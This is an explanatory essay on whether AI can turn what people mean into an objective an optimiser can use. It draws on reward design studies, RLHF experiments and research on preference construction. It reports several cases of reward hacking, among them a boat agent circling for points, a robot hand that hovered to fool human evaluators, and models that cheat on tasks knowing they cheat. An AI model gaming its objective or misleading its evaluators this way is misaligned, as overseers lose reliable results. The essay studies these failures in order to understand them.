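# Whether AI can turn what people mean into an objective an optimiser can use

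## The claim and the terms it needs

Specification, in machine learning, is the work of conveying to a system what its designers want it to do. Sometimes this is easy, as in the example Rudner and Toner (2021) give in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* of picking out the tiles of a picture test that contain a traffic light. For many other tasks, the designers know what they want and would recognise it on sight, but cannot put it into the precise form that an automated search needs. Language models work with ordinary language, so a model that can interpret what people mean might write the specification for them.

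A failure from 2016 shows the difficulty on a small scale. The AI company OpenAI trained a software agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the aim of the game as finishing quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that points would reflect racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

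People could see that this was wrong without a definition of racing. The *intended objective* is what a person wants achieved, as they would judge it on seeing the outcomes. Here, it was to finish the race quickly. The *stated objective* is the function, rule or text that the optimiser is given instead, which here was the game's points. Researchers also call it a *proxy* because it stands in for the intended objective. An *optimiser* is any procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on the stated objective.

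Many optimisers work by *hill-climbing*, which means making repeated small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Gradient-based training, the usual way of training neural networks, is a form of this. It calculates which direction to change each of the network's internal numbers to improve the score, changes them all slightly, and repeats. Hill-climbing compares options only by their scores, so if a boat scores higher by circling in a lagoon than by racing, the procedure favours circling, even if the person wanted the boat to race.

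The CoastRunners agent learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, which brings in two more terms. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and it is what training produces. The computer scientist Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes how they fit together: the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. In symbols, training looks for the policy that makes

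E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

as large as possible, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Three targets that keep coming back add to this sum for as long as the boat keeps circling.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the intended one. It also has a formal definition, as a relation between two reward functions. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind use the title phrase for the same behaviour, of which they had collected around 60 examples. The boat's circling, for example, was successful optimisation. They locate the fault in the task the designers specified, not in the learning algorithm.

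### What the claim says

The claim is that people understand their real objectives better than they can specify them to a hill-climbing algorithm.

This claim is a comparison, so it is weaker than it may sound. It requires only that people can judge results better than they can write down what they want, not that they fully understand their objectives or can explain them. There is decent evidence that they often can. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from hundreds of these choices, without anyone having to define a backflip. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that checking whether a result is what one wanted is often easier than specifying it in advance. The *specification gap* is the difference between what a person can recognise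 as wanted and what they can write down for an optimiser.

The words "to a hill-climbing algorithm" also matter, because a human player who hears "win the race" fills in the rest without help. The gap therefore depends on the recipient, and a better recipient might narrow it. Programmers had this idea long ago. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on the old Symbolics Lisp machines called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". After an error, a user could type it to have the computer guess the intended instruction, which worked surprisingly often.

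CoastRunners illustrates the claim less well than its fame suggests, because the researchers did not try to write down "finish the race quickly" and fail. They used the score the game already had and assumed that it would do. Krakovna and colleagues describe a better example, in which the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching it, and the agent flipped the red block over. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Those conditions are easy to write down once someone has thought of them, but the designers had no way of thinking of them all beforehand. For other tasks, such as Rudner and Toner's example of writing accurate and useful summaries of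 a text, it is hard to see what the list of conditions would contain. "Cannot specify" thus covers at least two problems, and a machine that helps with one may not help with the other.

### The hope, in six premises

If people already understand what they want and only struggle to write it down, a machine that shared their understanding could perhaps write it for them. Russell suggests something similar in an article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Since "we don't seem to know how to program" the right objective, he proposes that the robot learn what people care about by watching and interacting with them. OpenAI suggested a version of this for the boat, which was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function. That function might favour finishing the race because racing games usually have that goal.

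LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that natural language is necessary for reliably giving a machine complex human aims. LaCroix compares the designer of an AI system to someone who hires an agent, such as a homeowner with an estate agent. Problems arise in these arrangements largely because one side has information that the other lacks. Conveying complex aims requires a channel that can carry a lot of information, and LaCroix argues that natural language is the only known channel rich enough. Even if this is right, language may not be sufficient, and LaCroix presents the result as a lower bound on how hard the problem is.

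Call the step from a person's grasp of an objective to a stated objective *translation*. The hope that AI can do the translating then rests on six premises:

1. The person grasps the objective.
2. The person cannot write it down adequately for an optimiser.
3. An AI system can acquire the person's grasp of it.
4. The AI system can express that grasp in a form an optimiser can use.
5. The result holds up under optimisation, so that the outcomes which score highest are still outcomes the person wants.
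6. The system that comes out of the optimisation pursues the objective it was given.

Each of these can fail while the others hold.

A person may have no settled objective for an AI to identify. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which people's choices systematically break the axioms they would have to satisfy to be described as maximising a single quantity. Russell adds that preferences change with experience, so a machine must choose between helping the person of 2022 and the same person in 2035. In such cases, even a perfect translation of what people mean would not settle which objective to use. The objection applies much more strongly to objectives like "a good life" than to winning a boat race.

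Premise 2 is different because its failure is good news. If it fails, the person can write the objective well enough without a translator. Rudner and Toner observe that many of the tasks on which machine learning made the most progress in the 2010s had good enough proxies, such as misclassifying as few images as possible in a given set. Maier and colleagues nevertheless think that misspecification is inevitable. They write G for the true goal and M for the stated one, each of which assigns a number to every candidate model, and argue that human preferences are too vague and too dependent on context for M ever to equal G. In their view, turning implicit preferences into an explicit function is an old problem that remains unsolved. They may well be right that M never equals G, but the premise depends on whether M is close enough to G for the task, and showing that the two differ doesn't settle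 that.

An AI system may also pick up the wrong objective. OpenAI worried about its "common sense" reward function because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher. The 2022 Quanta column raised a broader doubt about whether machines could grasp humanlike concepts at all. Language models have since made that general doubt much harder to hold, but a system can have the concept of a race and still be wrong about what a particular person wants from one.

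Premise 4 is easy to overlook. The researchers understood boat racing perfectly well and still chose the wrong reward function. A machine that understands it only as well as they did might leave the same specification gap. For the hope to work, the machine must have some advantage over the person writing the objective. It might think of more of the missing conditions, or need so little compute that it can score every outcome itself, without a written rule.

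A stated objective can look right to everyone and still fail when an optimiser maximises it. OpenAI warned that a reward function that relies on a neural network could contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. Learning from human judgement can fail in a similar way. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the people scoring it. A strong algorithm finds the intricate solution that a slight misspecification allows and that a weak one may never find, so an objective that has worked for years can fail when someone improves the search.

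Finally, the objective can be perfect and the trained system can still do something else. Maier and colleagues give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the belief that training yields a model which satisfies its training objective, and they split the shortfall into three parts:

total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because no network of finite size can represent every function, estimation error because the training data are only a sample of the world, and optimisation error because the search stops before it reaches the best available answer. The assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. Even an image classifier that gets one picture in a million wrong fails this test. Estimation error is the most worrying of the three because it can leave a system tracking the wrong thing altogether.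 Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that had learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail when an insect appeared against another background. Better wording of the objective would not have helped there, and it does not obviously help with current models that cheat at a task even though they can identify what they are doing as cheating.

### Wiener, Russell and the split between defining and optimising

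The worry about misstated purposes predates most of the technology. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a December 1959 lecture published in *Science* the following May, the mathematician Wiener (1960) compared learning machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener also warned that a bottle factory run by a program for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learns strategy from war games may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country, if the rules for victory do not match the country's aims.

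Later retellings of Wiener's warning tend to drop its condition. If a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that we cannot step in before it has finished, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose put into it is the one we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People's ability to recognise a bad outcome protects them only when they see it in time. The researchers could watch the boat going round in circles, and it did no harm. Wiener expected bad results wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose and communicate it incompletely. People hope, in effect, that a language model would be less foreign because it is trained on human writing.

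In his version, Russell criticises how the whole field designs AI. In what he calls the standard model of AI, "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". This works for Go and other settings with artificial boundaries. In the real world, he argues, we have very little chance of specifying our objectives completely and correctly, and the omissions become more dangerous as machines become more capable. His remedy differs from the six premises in that he wants the machine to remain uncertain about what people prefer and keep treating their behaviour as evidence, rather than write down the right objective and pursue it as fixed. Someone could accept premises 1 to 3 and then adopt Russell's remedy, which doesn't require a finished translation.

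The terms for dividing up the problem come from work drawn together in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). In the *define-optimise* split, people first specify an objective that captures what they want, then use optimisation, such as reinforcement learning, to get the best behaviour under it. The hope about translation is a proposal for the first half. Premises 1 to 4 belong to that half and premise 6 to the second. Premise 5 belongs partly to each, because whether a definition is good enough depends on how hard something will optimise against it. Researchers still study the defining half in its own right. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a review of work on diffusion models, a type of network that generates images, follows human intent through its representation, the construction of proxies and the coordination of several objectives, and examines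 where information may get lost or distorted.

Kenton and colleagues describe a second split, between *intent* and *competence*, in which one first builds an agent that tries to do what a person wants and then makes it good at doing so. Such an agent could correct its own mistakes about what the person wants, which a fixed reward function cannot do. The define-optimise route to such an agent would use "try to assist the human" as the objective, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this objective is itself easy to misspecify, and the optimiser would then produce whatever the faulty version rewards.

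## What it means to grasp an objective without being able to write it down

The first premise is that the person grasps the objective, which can mean at least three things. The person may be able to recognise a good outcome on seeing it, rank two outcomes, or state the rule behind these judgements. An optimiser traditionally needs the rule, but the premise requires only that people can recognise good outcomes or rank them.

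*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives a general account of how people can have such an ability without being able to state the rule. Polanyi wrote that "There are things that we know but cannot tell", and this is now called *tacit knowledge*. Someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they keep their balance. Recognising faces, another of Polanyi's examples, is closer to this section's subject. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

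Premise 1 requires only the ability to judge, as in recognising a face, and not the ability to perform, as in cycling. Someone who could never do a backflip may still recognise a good one. Knowledge can also be tacit for one person and not for another. A physicist can write equations for how a bicycle balances even if the cyclist can't, so Polanyi's account supports premise 1 without showing that nobody could ever write the rule down.

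### Learning a backflip from comparisons

The backflip experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that human judgement can take the place of a written rule. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and could choose the better one, call them equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers used these answers to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would score an outcome and serves as the reward function.

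Three processes ran at once. The robot practised and learned to collect as much predicted reward as possible. A program took pairs of clips from the robot's recent behaviour and sent them to the person, favouring pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed. The reward model kept adjusting to fit all the person's answers so far.

A formula connects the rewards to the answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

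A and B are the two clips, and P is the probability that the person prefers A. The term r(A) is the reward that the model predicts for clip A, summed over its steps, and r(B) is the same for clip B. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to turn the difference between these totals into a probability. If the totals are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If A leads by 2, the probability is about 0.88, and if A leads by 5, it is above 0.99. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

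The network learns scores that would explain the choices, so nobody has to supply them. The formula uses only the difference between r(A) and r(B), so adding 100 to every clip's total would not change any prediction. The model can therefore learn that one clip is better than another without learning whether either is good. Similarly, early in training, when the robot moves at random, a person can say which of two clips is closer to a backflip even though neither contains one.

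Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 0.95, however large the difference in reward. They also discarded every pair that the person could not compare, a choice that matters for the objections below.

The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand:

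reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

The main term, backroll, is the speed of backward rotation. The bracket increases the reward when the robot is high up, when its motors push in the direction its joints are already moving, and when it travels backwards. No term measures whether the robot lands upright. The formula produced a backflip, but OpenAI judged it "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

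Retellings can overstate the backflip result. The researchers did write a reward for a backflip, so the experiment doesn't show that the task was impossible to specify. They also supplied the 900 comparisons and judged elegance themselves, based on a single handwritten attempt. Eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a reward function provide firmer evidence. Christiano and colleagues hid that function from the learning system and used 700 human comparisons instead, mostly from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. People's comparisons therefore contained most of the information a written reward would have supplied, at least on tasks simple enough for someone to have written one.

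The people involved could also describe the goal in words. The contractors had a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the researchers could tell one another that they wanted a backflip, although DeepMind (2017) presented the method as removing the need to specify a goal in advance. The researchers found it hard to turn "backflip" into a function of the robot's position, speed and joint movements, which is the translation people hope a language model can do.

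### When people cannot see what they are judging

People can understand an objective and still fail to recognise whether it has been met. The evaluators watching the simulated hand knew what grasping was, but they couldn't judge depth, so when the hand hovered between the object and the camera, it looked as if it were grasping the object. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the objective, by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

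These evaluators understood the objective, but they had seen only a misleading picture of the outcome, so their answers taught the reward model something else. A less dramatic failure occurred in the video game Qbert, where the agent never beat the first level with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. Whether a person can recognise success therefore depends on what they see and for how long.

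### A research programme built on judgement

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a general research direction. They assume that the user understands the objective only implicitly. They follow the define-optimise split, using a reward model trained on the user's feedback to define the objective.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" starts from the assumption that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". The paper's reasons are that most people learn what others intend, and that machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labelled examples. The paper adds that some intentions may have no crisp formal definition, in which case learning would be the only way to specify them.

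A second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, although checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. For tasks too complex for a person to evaluate alone, they propose that agents trained in this way help the person evaluate the next agent. They stress that this research direction may not succeed.

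They justify their ambition with a short existence argument. If at least one course of behaviour would count as aligned, then some reward function exists whose best policies produce aligned behaviour. The mathematics is sound, but the argument assumes that what counts as aligned is fixed before anyone asks the user about it. An animal in a photograph is a cat or a dog whatever the labeller thinks, whereas an intention may depend on when and how someone asks.

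### Whether there is a settled objective to grasp

Psychologists have studied this dependence for decades. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by Slovic, describes an experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In a typical pair, one bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, yet 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

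Economists who tried to show that such *preference reversals* were an artefact found that they persisted with larger stakes and clearer instructions. The usual explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the amount to be won, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Reversals also occur when people judge public programmes. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, people considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67 per cent preferred the programme that saved more lives. Other groups had to fill in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen that programme.

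Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) conclude that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, using whatever cues are available. If so, the r in the comparison formula may not exist before the comparison. Someone who trains a reward model on choices and someone who trains one on prices could get different objectives from the same people without either making a mistake. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats this as an opportunity, and reports experiments in which changing the wording of the question moved people's answers towards whichever model of preference the researchers had picked. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, covers methods like the one that taught the backflip.) The answers then fit the algorithm better, but it is harder to claim that the algorithm is simply finding out what people want.

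Slovic limits his conclusion to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Preference reversals disappeared in some experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Choosing the better of two backflips involves no comparable trade-off between money and risk.

Language-model training includes judgements of both sorts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person had rated an identical exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a friendly greeting, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Among pairs of similar items rated by the same person, scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 36 per cent in the other. Some similar items differed in meaning,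 so pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a better test. In those pairs, 71 per cent of ratings stayed within 15 points, but 17 per cent moved by more than 30. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls as maximally harmful, and a reworded version as not harmful at all.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from *non-attitudes*, which are answers people give when they have no opinion. A greeting gives an annotator almost nothing to have an opinion about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people's judgements are probably stable where one response is clearly better. Their data are also scores on a scale, and Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next may be unsure what the numbers mean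 but still reliably prefer a polite greeting to a rude one. The reworded reactor request is harder to explain in these ways.

### Criteria that change on contact with outputs

People's standards can also change because they have seen something new, which is a better reason. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine practitioners who had built products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs. The suggested task was to check 100 outputs, each listing up to three well-known people, places or other entities that a model had picked out from a tweet. Participants marked outputs good or bad and thought aloud, while EvalGen proposed criteria and looked for checks that matched their marks.

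Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, then relaxed it to most entities after seeing what the model produced. Another, unsure whether to accept a name taken from a hashtag, said "it's hard to know until you see it". EvalGen gave two participants the same check for hashtags, although one wanted the name Nike extracted from "#Nike" and the other did not.

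The study had nine participants working on one task, so it cannot show how common criteria drift is, and its sessions were too short to show whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle them, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. The study also found an unexpected gap between two of the three abilities. Participants could easily state a word limit but were bad at judging by eye whether a text met it, although a few lines of code can check this perfectly.

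*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) finds similar gaps in written criteria. Comparing pairs of responses during training yielded criteria that the original human-written lists lacked, such as supporting an answer with evidence and not padding it with detail.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart, with the same human-written idea included both times. Each researcher's two overall ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change could be distinguished from noise. But the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

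This result is weak evidence of drift, because the average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also fitted an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the gain vanished after subtracting the rise in the repeated idea's rating. The corrected estimate is so imprecise that a real gain of that size remains possible. There is better support for the finding that experts apply fairly steady priorities in a noisy way.

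### Values behind the preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a more philosophical objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out why. People build preferences from reasons, and their reasons use *thick* concepts, such as helpfulness or beauty, which both describe and evaluate. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. A list of rankings omits this reasoning, so it gives poor guidance on options unlike those already ranked.

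Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under each concept separately, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom, and find neither option better. This doesn't mean the options are tied. A slightly higher salary in one country would break a tie, but this choice might remain just as hard. The paper calls this a *preferential gap*. The comparison formula cannot express one because it gives every option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal. Discarding the pairs that people cannot compare removes the evidence of the gap, and the reward model will still give both options a number.

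This objection is stronger against treating preferences as the thing to learn than against premise 1. If people judge by applying concepts like helpfulness, they grasp something richer than their rankings, though it may not determine an answer to every question.

### How much of premise 1 survives

A person's grasp of an objective can be partial and changeable and still contain more than the written version, which is enough to support the claim about the specification gap. When one of Shankar's participants saw an output that met every criterion and was still bad, their judgement included something the criteria had left out. The same was true of the designers who rewarded the height of a Lego block when the robot flipped it over.

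Needing to see outputs first is also weaker evidence of an unsettled objective than it appears. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that ranked clips by a game's true score. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model needed comparisons of new behaviour even though the judge's objective never changed.

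However, people do not always revise a criterion because they have discovered what they want. The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that they had never needed all of them, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Their marks look the same either way, and the study did not ask whether they would go back to the stricter rule if a better model could meet it.

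So premise 1 holds more firmly for some objectives than for others. It is secure for a backflip or a boat race, where people can see the result and would give much the same answer tomorrow. For research ideas, it holds better for people's priorities than for any single verdict, and averaging repeated judgements should help. Averaging does not help with the road-safety programmes, because each way of asking produces a consistent answer and the answers conflict. Someone has to decide which way of asking counts, since more data from the same questions will not settle it. Where a person has a preferential gap, a translator that must return a single score will fill it in, and that part of the objective will come from the translator even if the rest matches what the person meant.

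## Why people who know what they want still write the wrong objective

Premise 2 is that people cannot write their objective down well enough for an optimiser. A fair test needs a goal that leaves no doubt about what the person wants, so that any failure must come from the writing. Booth, Knox and colleagues published such a test in 2023 in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*.

They used Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, and on each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for a single step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but on each later step thirst returns with probability 0.1. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so the agent should eat until it becomes thirsty, go to the water to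 drink, and then return to the food.

The 30 participants, whom the paper calls experts, came from four US research universities. Eighteen were PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function was four numbers, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or fed and thirsty or not. While an agent trained, participants could watch a graph of how many steps it spent fed. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

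Participants could have written a correct objective by scoring 1 whenever the agent was fed and 0 otherwise. This restates the goal, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it. But 97 per cent of participants used *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that should lead towards the goal, such as drinking. Designers do this because an agent that rarely receives a reward has little to learn from. Shaping is risky, and *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby and Zhou, 2022) concludes that rewards on every state are good only if someone designs them carefully.

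Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and counted how often an agent following it would be fed. A reward failed only if optimising it almost perfectly still gave the wrong behaviour. By this test, 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward that failed. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, but only 47 per cent did when the two were in opposite corners. The calculation also used each participant's chosen discount factor, so some failures may come from that setting rather than the four scores.

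### Good states and large totals

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and 83 per cent of them described ranking the states from best to worst. One participant gave 1 to the best state, being fed and not thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being hungry and thirsty. This participant thought thirst was worse than hunger, so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

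The ranking looks sensible, but a learning algorithm maximises the running total of the scores. Suppose that hungry and thirsty scores −1, hungry but not thirsty scores 0.8, and fed and not thirsty scores 1, with food and water six steps apart. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry. Thirst strikes on about one step in ten and the agent drinks at once, so it earns on average

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62 per step.

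An agent that goes back and forth walks six steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty. It then eats until thirst strikes, which takes ten steps on average (1 divided by 0.1), and walks six steps back, hungry and thirsty. Over those 22 steps it earns

(6 × 0.8 + 10 × 1 + 6 × (−1)) / 22 = 8.8 / 22 = 0.40 per step.

The agent that never eats earns about 50% more than the one that does what the designer wanted. These calculations assume that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food, which makes the trip look better than it is. They also ignore discounting, the step spent drinking, and the one step on which the agent is fed but already thirsty. Including those two steps, even with a score of 1 for the second, raises the figure for the trip to only 0.44.

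The problem is the size of the middle score. By the same arithmetic, staying at the water yields more reward whenever being hungry but not thirsty scores more than about 0.45. This threshold is about 0.75 when food and water are three steps apart and about 0.23 when they are nine apart, the shortest and longest distances in the smaller of the study's two grids. A designer who chose 0.6 would see the right behaviour at three steps and the wrong behaviour at six, which helps explain why so many rewards worked only in the easy layout. The participant's 0.3 also fails at nine steps, where staying yields 0.17 a step and the trip yields 0.13.

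About 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, but knowing this did not always prevent mistakes. One warned that a positive score for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water instead of looking for food. This participant still submitted a reward function that gave that state 0.5, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The same mistake is easy to make in even simpler settings. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox, one of Booth's co-authors, considers an agent that should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. It seems natural to give the agent 1 point for each move towards the goal, but it can then gain points forever by stepping away and back. Subtracting 1 point for every step until it arrives gives the right behaviour, because the total is then the negative of the journey time.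 Knox wonders whether the word "reward" misleads designers, since it suggests praise for a good move.

Designers of current AI agents have to avoid this trap too. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that work from images, compares rewarding an agent at each step for the evidence it holds with rewarding it for the change in that evidence. Under the first scheme, an agent that holds 80 per cent of the evidence for 20 steps and never answers collects 16, while one that progresses steadily to a complete answer collects only 10.5. The paper proves that the rewards around every loop add up to zero if and only if the reward for each step is a difference, h(after) − h(before), for some function h. In Hungry Thirsty, a designer could give the agent 0.8 when it quenches its thirst and take 0.8 away when thirst returns. The agent would still be encouraged to drink, but it would no longer gain reward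 by staying at the water.

### Why trial and error misses the mistake

Designers usually rely on trial and error to catch such mistakes. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. The method catches some errors. Seven of the 24 had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

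However, it tests a reward only under the conditions the designer happens to try. Booth and colleagues report that 68 per cent of participants *overfitted* their reward to their algorithm or its settings, so that it worked better there but less well elsewhere. One participant tried a reward with which a standard algorithm kept the agent fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps. The participant then submitted a different reward, with which the same algorithm kept the agent fed for about 1,000.

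The 68 per cent figure represents 15 of 22 people, and excludes anyone who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easy layout. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had discarded did clearly better than their final one under any of three standard algorithms. With several discarded rewards and three algorithms, that could easily happen by chance. Averaging across the three algorithms instead lowers the figure to 46 per cent.

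A computational experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the general point better. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how often the agents were fed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 means the same order. A designer who finds a reward that works has therefore learned that it works with those settings, but perhaps little about the reward alone.

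### Published rewards for self-driving cars

The participants had an hour and a toy problem. Researchers who publish in leading venues have months, so their rewards might be better. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They devised eight sanity checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first five reveals a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

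| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, such as keeping to the lane's centre, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Wrong order | A worse drive gets a higher total than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Wrong attitude to risk | The reward favours driving even when crashes are too frequent | 9 of 9 rewards |
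| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits something that matters, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10, in the reviewers' judgement |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward to improve the agent's results | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
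| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem it set the agent | 9 of 10 papers |

The second check only requires comparing two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Anyone would prefer the second, so it should have the higher total reward. Suppose, as in Knox's lecture, that the car gets 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. Four good steps followed by a crash give 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, while staying parked gives 0, so the drive that ends in a crash gets the higher total.

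Seven of the nine published rewards that allowed the calculation had this fault. In one of them, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues, a car receives (v − 40)/40 at each step, where v is its speed between 40 and 80 kilometres an hour, and loses 10 for a collision. At top speed it receives 1 a step, so the reward from 11 steps outweighs the penalty for a crash. A drive has many steps, so the penalty is less severe than it may look next to the reward for one step.

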